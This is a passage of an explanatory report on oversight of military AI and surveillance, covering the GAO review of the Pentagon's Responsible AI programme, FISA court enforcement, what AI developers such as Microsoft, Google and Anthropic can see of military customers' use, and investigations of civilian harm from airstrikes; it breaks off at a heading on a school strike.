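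The tenets are only weakly binding. Alissa Czyz directed a review of them at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. She told KJZZ that they are "a memo, right, at the end of the day", rather than a department instruction (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Directive 3000.09, by contrast, names officials who must approve certain weapons.

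That review, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, came out on 14 October 2026 in response to a request in a Senate committee report. It found the programme short of staff and well behind its plan. The Pentagon had authorised ten Responsible AI posts in 2023 but had filled only three by February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the AI office was restructuring. The plan was about four years old by April 2026, when the office's records listed 29 of its 64 lines of effort (45 per cent) as incomplete.

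The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), officials said other work had got in the way, including guidance on generative AI. Four components told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that closer collaboration could have eased. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the GAO review, says, for example, that the Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its share of the 2022 plan and that the Air Force struggled to learn what others were doing while it set up its own governance.

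Nobody appears to have decided to suspend the council. It has no charter setting out its duties or how often it must meet, so a few busy officials could stop holding meetings without breaking a rule. GAO warned that the meetings could stop again.

### What officials from ten projects told GAO

GAO also surveyed ten components about one AI project each between 12 June and 14 August 2025. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The table combines answers reported in KJZZ, Military Times and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

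| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it, three did not know |
| Requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | Four said the project had none |
| Oversight bodies in their guidance | Nine had set them up or begun to |
| Oversight activities in their guidance | Seven had taken steps to set them up |
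| Sharing tools and good practice | Six said it would help them apply the tenets |

The three "don't know" answers are the most worrying for anyone who hopes to investigate an incident later. But Czyz pointed out that some of the projects were at an early stage. A team with only a prototype may reasonably not know who will monitor the finished product. The answer would be much harder to excuse from a team whose software was already ranking targets.

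Three "don't know" answers out of ten are enough to show that a problem exists, but not how common it is. The Pentagon had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. If GAO had picked its ten at random, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share would run from about 7 to 65 per cent, or 25 to 247 of the 378 projects. GAO did not draw a random sample, so even this range may be wrong, and it cautioned against applying the results to the whole department.

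The survey also relied on project officials' accounts of their own work. Four components had identified no operational risks, which could mean that their projects were safe or that they had not looked carefully. Seven expected continuous monitoring, but GAO would have to return after deployment to check whether it happened.

According to Bot Mutiny, GAO surveyed the five armed services within the department, three defence agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. It did not survey Central Command, which ran the air campaign against Iran, so the survey does not show whether anyone there monitored Maven's target rankings during the war.

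In their written answers, two services described practical obstacles that better attendance at meetings would not remove. The Marine Corps said Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much of the most dangerous work takes place. The Air Force said it had too little information about the data and algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models.

### The Pentagon's reply

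GAO recommended that the AI office write a charter for the council and deal with the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both in an email. In the KJZZ report, a GAO representative confirmed to NPR that the Pentagon had done neither by 22 October. The Pentagon did not answer NPR's question about when it would.

Allowing more than eight days to write a charter is reasonable. The staffing recommendation is harder to reconcile with what officials had already told GAO, which was that they expected to leave the posts empty. GAO has also asked Congress to order the department to act on older recommendations, including one to define each organisation's responsibilities for AI. Representative Don Bacon, a Republican from Nebraska, had complained at a hearing in May 2025 about "too little clarity in who is responsible for what", according to Military Times.

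A charter would make the next lapse easier to spot, because outsiders could compare meeting dates with the required schedule. More staff could visit more projects. But neither recommendation would entitle the council to see a component's logs, or let it stop a deployment or penalize an officer who ignored its advice.

The Pentagon's leaders have also changed what "Responsible AI" means. According to GAO, the department's AI strategy of January 2026, under which the council now works, specified that Responsible AI should use models free of developers' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. In a speech the same month, Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Supporters of Responsible AI reply that officers adopt a system faster when they have reason to trust it, an argument the Pentagon made in 2022. Both claims could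 be true of different systems, because an unreliable targeting tool can kill people before anyone discovers the fault, a greater harm than the time wasted by an unreliable scheduling tool.

The AI office has moved down the hierarchy. Its head used to report directly to the deputy secretary of defense. On 14 August 2025 the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, made the office report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead, as the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) describes. He did this to speed up the adoption of AI. The Responsible AI Division therefore works for the under secretary, Emil Michael, who also led the negotiations with Anthropic. An official whose job is to develop technology quickly has little reason to fill posts whose holders may slow it down.

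In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office, after Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new name does not change any regulation. The redesigned website matters more to outside reviewers because it lists only the head of the office and his deputy, while earlier versions named other officials (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). Pentagon spokespeople also declined to confirm who runs the Maven programme. A reviewer with legal powers could find that out in a day, but a journalist or member of the public may not be able to.

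### NATO's board and Britain's directive

NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board is mostly advisory. Each member country nominates one person, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society, so the board could be more independent than the Pentagon's council, which is made up of Pentagon staff. NATO says the board is meant to write toolkits and a certification standard for responsible AI, and to help members share good practice.

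The board gets much of its information from the people it oversees. The people who run NATO's own AI projects periodically assess whether they have followed the alliance's six principles, which include lawfulness and reliability. Self-assessment takes few resources and can make a team consider a risk it had overlooked, but it also lets a team that has skipped steps decide how to describe what it did. National forces do not have to use the board's tools, which seriously limits the board's reach because most of the weapons and soldiers in NATO operations belong to member countries. Under its terms, the board must also avoid creating "unnecessary barriers" to rapid adoption.

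Britain has gone further by making its guidance compulsory. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is a directive that all ministry staff must apply, from the first idea for a system to its disposal. It covers software that recommends courses of action as well as robots and drones, so a tool like Maven would not be exempt merely because it does not fire a weapon.

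Some of the directive's requirements are easy to check. Documents and images made with the help of AI must be labelled as such. For parts of a system with major risks, staff should record why they chose AI over existing technology and have that decision agreed at the appropriate level. Other requirements are as vague as the Pentagon's. For instance, people must "appropriately" understand an AI system, and whoever owns the risk decides how much evidence is needed.

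JSP 936 allows for AI that cannot meet every requirement. Teams may adapt the rules, but they must assess and manage the additional risk. This is a sensible way to handle exceptions because it gives a reviewer a document to ask for. The heads of the ministry's main divisions, and the commanding officers and managers they delegate to, are still responsible for compliance. JSP 936 gives a reviewer better rules to work with than the Pentagon's tenets do, but somebody outside the project still needs to check that teams follow its compulsory rules.

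### A court that approves procedures

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978, is much better placed to demand answers. The chief justice chooses its 11 judges from the ordinary federal courts for terms of up to seven years. They already have lifetime appointments there, so no intelligence agency can threaten their careers. The judges work in secret and usually hear only from the government, though since 2015 they have been able to call on outside lawyers in important cases.

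In 2008 Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, allowing agencies to collect the messages of foreigners abroad and compel American companies to help. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the procedures that govern whom the agencies may target, what they may keep and how they may search it, but does not approve each target. If the court finds a defect, it can order the government to fix it within 30 days or stop using the affected part of the programme.

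The court's rules also require the government to report violations, and a voluntary council has no comparable requirement. When officials learn that an agency has not complied with an order, they must immediately tell the judge what happened, what they will change, and what they propose to do with any information the agency should not have obtained.

### The telephone records

In January 2009 such a report revealed a failure that had gone on for more than two and a half years. Since May 2006 the court had let the National Security Agency (NSA) collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed who called whom, when, and for how long, but not what they said. To protect people with no link to terrorism, the court let analysts search the records for a number only if they had a reasonable, articulable suspicion that it was linked to a terrorist group.

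The NSA also used an alert list to check incoming records automatically each day against phone numbers of interest. In mid-January 2009, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list had passed the suspicion test, and the other 89 per cent should not have been there. The agency had repeatedly told the court that every number on the list met the standard, and the judges had kept renewing the programme on that basis.

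Judge Reggie Walton demanded sworn explanations. The NSA replied that no single person had understood the whole technical system. Its lawyers and engineers had different ideas of which records the court's rule covered. On 2 March 2009 Walton wrote that the agency had violated the safeguards so often that this part of the programme had "never functioned effectively". He let the programme continue but required the NSA to get the court's approval for each search except in emergencies. The agency then carried out a full technical review and found further violations. In September the court let it approve searches itself again.

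The case is relevant to designing reviews of military AI because the reports could have been wrong without anyone lying. A lawyer who describes a system to a reviewer may be repeating what an engineer said about an earlier version. A reviewer can guard against this by asking to see the system run on real inputs and comparing the result with the written description.

### The FBI's searches

The FBI receives part of the data collected under Section 702 and can search it for Americans' names, phone numbers and email addresses. Each search needs a proper purpose, such as finding foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime, and a reasonable basis for expecting to find that information. In October 2018 Judge James Boasberg found the FBI's procedures inadequate because the bureau was not recording which searches concerned Americans and did not require staff to write down their justification for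 a search before reading the results. A reviewer who found a suspicious name in the logs therefore had to ask the agent to recall the reason for the search, sometimes months later.

The government appealed and lost on the record-keeping requirement in July 2019. The FBI then agreed to keep the records and write the justifications, but the improper searches continued. An April 2022 court opinion disclosed more than 278,000 of them. FBI staff had searched for 133 people arrested around the time of the protests over George Floyd's murder, and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst who ran the donor search said the campaign was a target of foreign influence, but only eight of the names had strong enough ties to foreign activity to justify a search.

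Starting in 2021, the FBI changed its software as well as its training. A search of its files had included Section 702 data unless the user excluded it, so some staff searched the data without meaning to. Under the new system, users had to choose to include it. Lawyers also had to approve large batches of searches. Searches of the Section 702 data fell sharply, according to annual counts from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

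| Twelve months to the end of November | FBI searches for Americans in Section 702 data |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |

These figures count all searches, proper and improper. The 2021 figure is also unusually high because more than half of that year's searches came from one investigation into foreign hackers attacking American infrastructure. An internal FBI audit, which is a better measure of compliance, found that 82 per cent of sampled searches met the standard before the reforms and 96 per cent did afterwards. If the later rate held for all 119,383 searches in 2022, roughly 4,800 would still have been improper, which is a large number but far fewer than before.

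The fall in the count may also overstate the improvement. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2025 that FBI staff had used a filtering tool to pull out particular people's communications. The system did not treat these uses as searches or record them in the query log, so nobody could audit them in the ordinary way. The inspector general still concluded that the widespread misuse of earlier years had ended.

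### Why the court found violations, and why they lasted

Logs were essential to finding the FBI's violations. Justice Department lawyers compared samples of searches with the reasons staff gave for them. They could do this much more effectively once the FBI had to identify searches for Americans and record a justification. The violations then had to be reported to a judge, even though the report might embarrass the agency that supplied it.

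The agencies also had a strong reason to respond because they needed the court's approval to continue. In 2011 the NSA admitted that some of its internet collection gathered bundles of messages, including tens of thousands a year between people inside the United States. Judge John Bates refused to approve part of the agency's procedures. Within two months the NSA wrote stricter procedures, and it later deleted the data it had collected under the old ones. In 2017 the agency ended one type of collection after the court delayed its approval over improper searches.

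The court had real power, but it still took years to bring the FBI under control. It has no inspectors of its own to watch analysts search, so it depends on the Justice Department, part of the same government as the agencies, to find most violations and describe them accurately. The judges were also reluctant to end programmes that officials said were preventing attacks, and often renewed them with new conditions instead. In November 2020 Boasberg reported apparently widespread violations by the FBI but approved its procedures, partly because the bureau had only recently begun its reforms.

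Secrecy also kept the public from applying pressure. The public did not see Walton's 2009 findings until 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked documents about the phone records programme. The opinion that mentioned 278,000 improper searches stayed secret for 13 months. Members of the congressional intelligence committees could learn of violations earlier but could not discuss them openly with voters.

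A reviewer of military AI could use the same methods without approving individual strikes. For example, permission to use a targeting model could expire every 12 months. To renew it, the command would have to produce a log of the model's recommendations, the officers' reasons for accepting them, and a list of every known breach. The reviewer would also need its own technical staff to test whether the log was complete, which might help it catch an unlogged function sooner than the surveillance court did.

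Copying the court would be difficult for two reasons. A computer cannot log an officer's judgment the way it logs a search. The court's authority also rests partly on Americans' constitutional right to privacy, and foreigners in a war zone have no equivalent right that an American court will enforce. Congress could create a reviewer for AI targeting by statute, but the people the reviewer protected could not vote in congressional elections.

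### The privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counter-terrorism programmes from outside the agencies that run them. Congress made it an independent agency in 2007 and gave it the right to see government records, including classified ones. It can examine whether a programme is worthwhile as well as whether officials follow the rules. In 2014 it concluded that the bulk collection of phone records, which the surveillance court had been approving for eight years, lacked a proper legal basis. It also found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation.

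The board publishes recommendations but cannot order an agency to follow them. Congress or the president decides what to do with them. In 2023, a majority of the board recommended that the FBI obtain a judge's approval before reading the results of searches for Americans. Congress rejected a similar requirement the following year.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has access to records, but it lost its quorum of three in January 2025, when President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members. One of its five seats was already vacant, so only one member, a Republican, remained. Without a quorum, the board could no longer open new investigations or issue official reports, even though Congress had not changed its mandate.

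Two of the dismissed members sued. In May 2025 Walton, the judge who had dealt with the phone records in 2009, ruled that the dismissals were unlawful, but an appeals court suspended his decision while the government appealed. The surveillance court is harder to disable this way because the president cannot dismiss its judges. A law creating a reviewer for military AI would need to protect the reviewer's members as well as its access. It could forbid dismissal without cause and let members stay until their successors take office, although the Supreme Court has become more willing to let presidents remove the heads of independent agencies.

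## What an AI developer can see after it supplies a military

An AI developer has none of the surveillance court's powers over a military customer. It can learn how the customer uses its model only from records on its own computers, staff who help run the system, the customer, and the press. How much it can learn depends first on whose computers run the model.

Usage data reveal much less than content, which means the prompts, files and answers themselves. Usage data show which account was active, when, and how much storage or computing it used, and a cloud company needs them to bill its customers. They could show that an account sent 50,000 requests in one night, but someone would have to read the content to learn whether those requests were about spare parts or about people.

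### Three places to run a model

When the model runs in the developer's own cloud, every prompt passes through the developer's machines. The developer can log usage data and content, and it can close an account within minutes. The contract determines whether its staff may read the content and whether it may close the account.

A connected server is in the customer's building but keeps a link to the developer. The link might carry licence checks, software updates and usage totals while the prompts stay on site. Microsoft (2025) said in a statement about its work for Israel that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, and that this is typical of such software. If the software needs a valid licence to run, the developer can refuse to renew the licence. But the customer can disconnect the server, which may keep working for a long time afterwards.

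An air-gapped deployment has no network link to the developer. In April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility into its models and no "kill switch" for them once the Pentagon has deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Before delivery, the developer can still train a model to refuse certain requests, and afterward it can withhold the next version.

| | Developer's own cloud | Connected server on the customer's site | Air-gapped deployment |
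|---|---|---|---|
| What the system logs | Usage data, and content if the developer keeps it | Whatever the customer records on site, plus any usage totals sent to the developer | Whatever the customer chooses to record |
| Who can read the logs | The customer, and the developer as far as the contract allows | The customer; the developer sees only what the link carries | The customer |
| How the developer can stop service | Close the account | End the licence or the updates | Withhold later versions |

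Because of these differences, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* would confine sensitive uses to a cloud that the company can monitor and suspend.

Staff can learn things that the logs do not show. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Microsoft gave the Israeli government emergency help with rescuing hostages, approving some requests and refusing others. Microsoft could judge each request because the government had to ask for help, which a customer who already has an account and knows how to use it does not need to do.

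### Secrecy, resellers and privacy

Classification can prevent a company from learning what some of its own employees know. Google and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion cloud contract with Israel in 2021, known as Project Nimbus. Internal Google documents described in The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) provide for a "Classified Team" of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive information that they could not share with Google. Such a team might know exactly what a customer is doing but be unable to tell a review body at headquarters, even if a reviewer asked only whether it had seen a breach.

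Resellers make it harder for a developer to see how a military uses its model. Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks through Palantir, which builds models from several developers into its own products. If an integrator sends all its customers' requests from one account, the developer sees only one high-volume customer and cannot tell which military unit sent which request. On an isolated network, it cannot see even the combined traffic. A developer can require the integrator to report breaches, but the integrator may be reluctant to report one of its most valuable customers.

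Privacy promises limit what developers can see, even in their own clouds. Several Google employees told TIME in 2024 that the company has limited insight into how governments use its infrastructure and might be unable to check whether they were breaking its acceptable use policy. When Microsoft investigated an Israeli intelligence unit in 2025, it did not open any of the unit's files. The company's president, Brad Smith, told staff in an email, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, that Microsoft does not read customers' content in this type of investigation.

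The promise is reasonable, because hospitals and newspapers use the same cloud and would not want Microsoft to open their files whenever somebody accused them of something. But a military contract could include an exception that allows a small group of reviewers to read a sample of the customer's prompts.

### What a sample of records can show

Suppose a developer has such a clause and its reviewers read records chosen at random. Let p be the share of records that involve a violation, r the chance that a reviewer recognises a violation when a record involves one, and n the number of records read. The chance of finding a violation in any one record is pr, so the chance of finding none in n records is (1 − pr)^n. The chance of finding at least one is therefore 1 − (1 − pr)^n.

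| Violation rate (p) | Chance of recognising one (r) | Records read (n) | Chance of at least one finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 300 | 95% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 300 | 78% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 300 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 300 | 14% |

Reading 300 records at five minutes each takes 25 hours, so a small team could do it every month. Finding rare violations takes far more work. For those in the last row of the table, the reviewers would have to read about 6,000 records to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one, which would take one person about three months.

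A sample with no violations is also weaker evidence of compliance than it sounds. If the military sends 100,000 requests a month and 0.5 per cent of them, or 500, break the rules, reviewers who read 300 requests at random would have about a 22 per cent chance of finding no violations, even if they recognised every violation they read.

The formula assumes that the reviewers sample from all the records. Suppose the military makes 50,000 requests in the developer's cloud and 50,000 on an air-gapped network, and 1,000 of the 100,000 are violations. If 900 of those happen on the air-gapped network, the violation rate in the cloud is only 0.2 per cent, and the chance of finding a violation in 300 cloud records falls to about 45 per cent. If all 1,000 happen on the air-gapped network, the chance is zero, however many cloud records the reviewers read. This could happen even if the military were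 not hiding anything, because it would naturally do its most sensitive work on its most isolated network.

The value of r depends on the rule. Mass surveillance is visible only as a pattern across many requests, because a single request to profile one person may look like ordinary police work. A reviewer who read 300 such requests might approve them all, while a colleague who only counted requests per account would notice that one office had profiled 50,000 people. The content of requests matters more for targeting, but even a full record of the prompt and the answer would not show how carefully an officer checked the target afterwards.

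### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The best-documented case of a supplier investigating a military's use of its technology concerns Unit 8200, the Israeli counterpart of the NSA. In May 2025, after complaints from employees and the public, Microsoft announced the result of a first review, for which it had interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents with help from an outside firm. It reported finding no evidence that anyone had used its cloud platform, Azure, or its AI to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken the terms of service. Microsoft acknowledged that the review did not cover the customer's own servers or government clouds run by other companies.

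Less than three months later, journalists from +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian published a different account, based on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources at the company and in Israeli intelligence. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, Unit 8200 had put recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls into a separate, customised area of Azure. By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though the journalists could not tell how much of it belonged to the unit. Three intelligence sources said officers had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said the system had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

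The two gaps that Microsoft acknowledged in May do not explain how its first review missed this. The data were in Microsoft's own cloud, where the company could see how much storage the customer was using. Its engineers had worked with the unit every day, and some of the leaked documents were Microsoft's own planning papers. But those papers do not seem to have included the project's purpose, and 11,500 terabytes could hold drone video or backups as easily as phone calls. A spokesperson said that Microsoft had never known of any surveillance of civilians, but an intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at its Israeli subsidiary had heard enough to work it out.

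Some people in the company may have known and not told headquarters. Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy* reports that investigators later examined conflicts of loyalty among staff in Tel Aviv. Several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists. Reviewers who rely on interviews need to know whether the people they interview have such ties, particularly if secrecy rules give those people a lawful reason to say little.

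Microsoft opened a second review on 15 August and hired the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical consultants, to conduct it. The investigators again did not read the customer's content. They read Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and found evidence for "elements" of the press reports, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith credited the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. The second review found more than the first partly because the journalists had identified the customer, the data centre and the kind of file to ask about.

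On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had disabled specified subscriptions, including certain cloud storage and AI services. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the terms. Microsoft did not have to prove what was in the files. Other developers could likewise require a customer to explain itself or lose the service when usage data and documents raise a serious suspicion, without needing to read secret files.

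The cut-off was the first known case of an American technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military during the Gaza war, but it came 50 days after the press investigation. According to Davies and Abraham (2025) in *Israel/OPT*, Unit 8200 seems to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of publication, and intelligence sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. The military also kept its other Microsoft services. Microsoft enforced its terms but probably did not end the surveillance.

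Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that Microsoft's headquarters went on to investigate how other Israeli units used its technology. The head of Microsoft Israel left in May 2026, and the company's final summary followed in June. The Decoder (2026) notes that the summary leaves out his departure and those of several other managers. In it, Microsoft promises to review national security contracts more strictly before signing, look more closely at how it handles employees' security clearances in some countries, and check periodically whether projects have changed. Employees can also now report concerns anonymously through Trusted Technology Review. These changes would help with a case like Unit 8200, in which employees probably had some of the missing information, but they don't let Microsoft read a military customer's content.

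### Project Nimbus

Google also supplies Israel from a cloud it runs itself, but it gave up much of the control Microsoft kept. Three months before Google won the Nimbus contract in 2021, an internal report warned that the company would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used the software. Google would also have no right to restrict what information the government, including the defence ministry and the security service, moved to the cloud. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy Google had hired, advised it to withhold AI tools from the Israeli military. The Intercept reported in 2022 that the defence ministry could use all of Google Cloud's AI tools.

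Google says that the Israeli ministries using Nimbus have agreed to its terms of service and acceptable use policy. It also says that the contract is not meant for secret or especially sensitive work, or for military work connected with weapons or intelligence. But contract documents and an internal email seen by The Intercept (2024) show that "adjusted" terms drafted jointly by Google and Israel apply instead of Google's general terms.

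Leaked documents from Israel's finance ministry show that the contract forbids Google and Amazon to cut off Israel's access even if Israel breaks their terms of service, according to a +972 investigation republished by The Wire. A company that cut off access would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties. Israel may use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. For a reviewer at Google, this has much the same effect as an "all lawful purposes" clause in an American contract, except that the relevant law is the customer's own and the penalties discourage the company from acting on a breach.

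The secrecy also limits what outside investigators can see. According to Google's internal report, the company would have to resist foreign governments' requests for Nimbus data. According to the leaked documents, Google and Amazon would also use coded payments to alert Israel if a foreign court made them hand over data and banned them from saying so. A payment of 1,000 shekels, for example, would stand for the United States, whose dialling code is 1. Both companies deny evading their legal obligations, and Israel's finance ministry says the suggestion that it compels companies to break the law is baseless.

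Israeli officials wanted these terms because they feared that a court, or pressure from employees and shareholders, might make a supplier withdraw. The companies reportedly beat Microsoft to the contract partly because they were willing to accept the terms. If Unit 8200 did move its recordings to Amazon, it left a supplier that could suspend the service for one that had promised not to. A military that dislikes one developer's oversight can buy from another, so the developers that check their customers most carefully may be the first to lose them.

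### Claude and the raid in Venezuela

In January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, reportedly using Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. The public knows very little about what Claude did. It might have summarised intercepted messages, translated documents or helped to plan a route. Axios relied mainly on an unnamed senior official, who said that people were shot during the raid, and its account does not explain the model's role.

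The official claimed that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir about the raid. Anthropic denied this, and the claim contributed to the contract dispute that followed. If the claim is true, Anthropic probably had to ask Palantir, its reseller, because it had no log of its own. The company told Axios that the government was using Claude "in line with our Usage Policy". Two months later it told the appeals court that it could not see its models once they were deployed. At least for classified networks, then, its assurance could rest only on what the Pentagon and Palantir had told it, since it had no sample of its own to check (n = 0 in the sampling formula).

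A complete log might still have shown no violation of Anthropic's two limits, because a raid by soldiers on a foreign leader is not obviously mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous warfare. But a reviewer would need to know what Claude did before ruling one out.

### The military's objection to being watched

Armed forces have good reasons to keep suppliers away from their logs. A request to rank forty missile batteries is effectively a target list, and if a copy is on a developer's server, an enemy can try to steal it or recruit an employee who can read it. Insiders also leak, as they did when documents and sources exposed Unit 8200. Microsoft's critics considered that a public service, but an intelligence officer would consider it a serious security breach. Some members of the unit had already been uneasy about storing sensitive material abroad.

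A supplier's power to suspend service worries commanders even more. The company might switch off a model during an operation because of a court order, a staff protest or a false alarm, and soldiers could die as a result. Even if it never used this power, the company would have some influence over what the military dared to do.

However, a contract could grant the power to read logs without the power to suspend service. The logs could stay on the military's network, where reviewers with clearances would read a random sample 90 days after they were recorded, when most of the targets in it were out of date. The reviewers would tell the developer only how many records they read and how many breaches of each rule they found. They could also work for a neutral auditor whom both sides accept, as in the proposed company framework.

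Such reviewers could end up like Google's Classified Team, knowing about a breach but unable to tell anyone who could act on it. To prevent this, the contract would have to state in advance which facts may leave the network. Even releasing the number of breaches could worry a military, because a journalist who read "three breaches of the surveillance rule" would know there was something to look for. But this risks embarrassing the military more than it endangers an operation, and secrecy rules should not protect a customer from embarrassment.

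Suspension is harder to reconcile with military needs. A developer could promise never to interrupt a running system and rely on slower measures, such as refusing new versions or declining to renew the contract. It could also cut off only some services, as Microsoft did when it left Israel's cybersecurity services running. But slower measures give a customer time to move its data and continue its work elsewhere, as Unit 8200 apparently did even without formal notice. A duty to preserve the logs would at least let an investigator see later what had happened.

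The objection is therefore strong against a remote off switch for a model that soldiers depend on in combat, but weak against letting people with clearances read a sample later. A single developer would still struggle to get even this audit into a contract, because the Pentagon has agreements with eight other companies for its classified networks, and any of them could offer to do without it. If the Pentagon put the same audit clause in every supplier's contract, as it did with "any lawful use", no developer would lose business by asking for it.

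## Investigations after civilians are harmed

Preserved logs help only if somebody investigates, and after a strike that person usually belongs to the armed force that fired. An allegation of civilian harm can pass through six steps:

1. Report. A relative, an aid group, a journalist or the force's own aircrew reports that a strike harmed civilians.
2. Credibility assessment. Staff compare the report with strike records and video, and decide whether the force probably caused the harm.
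3. Investigation. An officer or the military police collect evidence about what happened and why.
4. Finding. A commander or prosecutor decides whether anyone broke a rule or a law.
5. Discipline or redress. The force punishes those responsible, or compensates the victims.
6. Publication. The force releases its conclusions.

The order of the steps varies, and a government can pay a family without blaming anyone. The military calls a report credible when it judges that its forces probably harmed civilians, but it may still decide that nobody did anything wrong.

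### The New York Times files

In December 2021 The New York Times published confidential Pentagon assessments of 1,311 reports that airstrikes in Iraq and Syria had harmed civilians between 2014 and 2018. The reporter Azmat Khan had requested the documents, and the newspaper had sued to get them. Khan also visited nearly 100 of the strike sites.

The military accepted 216 of the reports, or about 16 per cent, at the credibility assessment. Investigators had visited the site in one case and interviewed survivors or witnesses in two. Otherwise they worked mainly from strike logs and aerial video. An assessor could reject a report because no strike in the log matched the place and time, or because the video showed no civilians. But some of the videos lasted only seconds, and aerial video cannot show people inside buildings.

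Even a report that the military accepted could badly understate the harm. In July 2016, US special forces bombed what they believed were three Islamic State staging areas near the Syrian village of Tokhar, and reported killing 85 fighters. The military later conceded that seven to 24 civilians might have died among the fighters. Khan found that the bombs had hit houses where families were sheltering, and that more than 120 villagers had died.

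Earlier fieldwork suggests that this was part of a wider undercount. In 2017 Khan and the journalist Anand Gopal published a survey of 103 strike sites around Mosul, Iraq. One in five of the strikes had killed civilians, while the US-led coalition's figures implied a rate of about 0.6 per cent. The survey covered areas that the coalition had bombed heavily, so the rate may have been lower elsewhere, but that is unlikely to explain a thirtyfold difference.

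None of the files recorded a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action, and the military had made fewer than a dozen condolence payments. The Pentagon may spend up to $3 million a year on such payments under a limit set by Congress, but it made none in 2020.

Captain Bill Urban, a spokesman for US Central Command (Centcom), replied that mistakes happen even with the best technology and that the military tries to learn from them. He said the military investigated every credible instance and regretted each loss of innocent life. The Pentagon has also long argued that outside groups cannot see its classified video and intelligence. That is a fair point about any single case, but it does not explain why the military so rarely spoke to the people who had been there.

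### The Pentagon's civilian harm policy

In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the operators mistook an aid worker for a militant. The Air Force's inspector general blamed errors and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. He found no violation of the law, and the Pentagon did not punish anyone.

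Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin responded to the strike and the Times files with an action plan in August 2022 and DoD Instruction 3000.17 in December 2023. The instruction established common procedures for assessing and investigating reports of harm, and directed commands to consider information from outside groups. The plan also placed specialists in the commands to map the civilians around a target and question the staff's assumptions before a strike.

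The plan also set up the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. The centre studies past cases, trains staff and advises commanders. It cannot stop a strike or discipline anyone, and the commands still investigate themselves. But it gave the Pentagon a permanent staff whose job was to notice repeated mistakes.

Pete Hegseth, who became defense secretary in January 2025, thinks restrictive rules endanger American troops, and has promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), he cut the staff of several civilian harm teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one. The centre's place in law did not prevent these cuts, and the privacy board likewise lost its quorum despite its statute.

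Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress in 2026 that the command was working to improve civilian harm mitigation, and in October it held a symposium on the subject with technical experts and foreign allies, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The new targeting doctrine also has more on civilian harm than the last edition, which the Joint Staff called one of its "key updates" in the Bloomberg report that NDTV republished. The symposium and the doctrine do not replace the nine people who left Centcom's team.

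### The school in Minab

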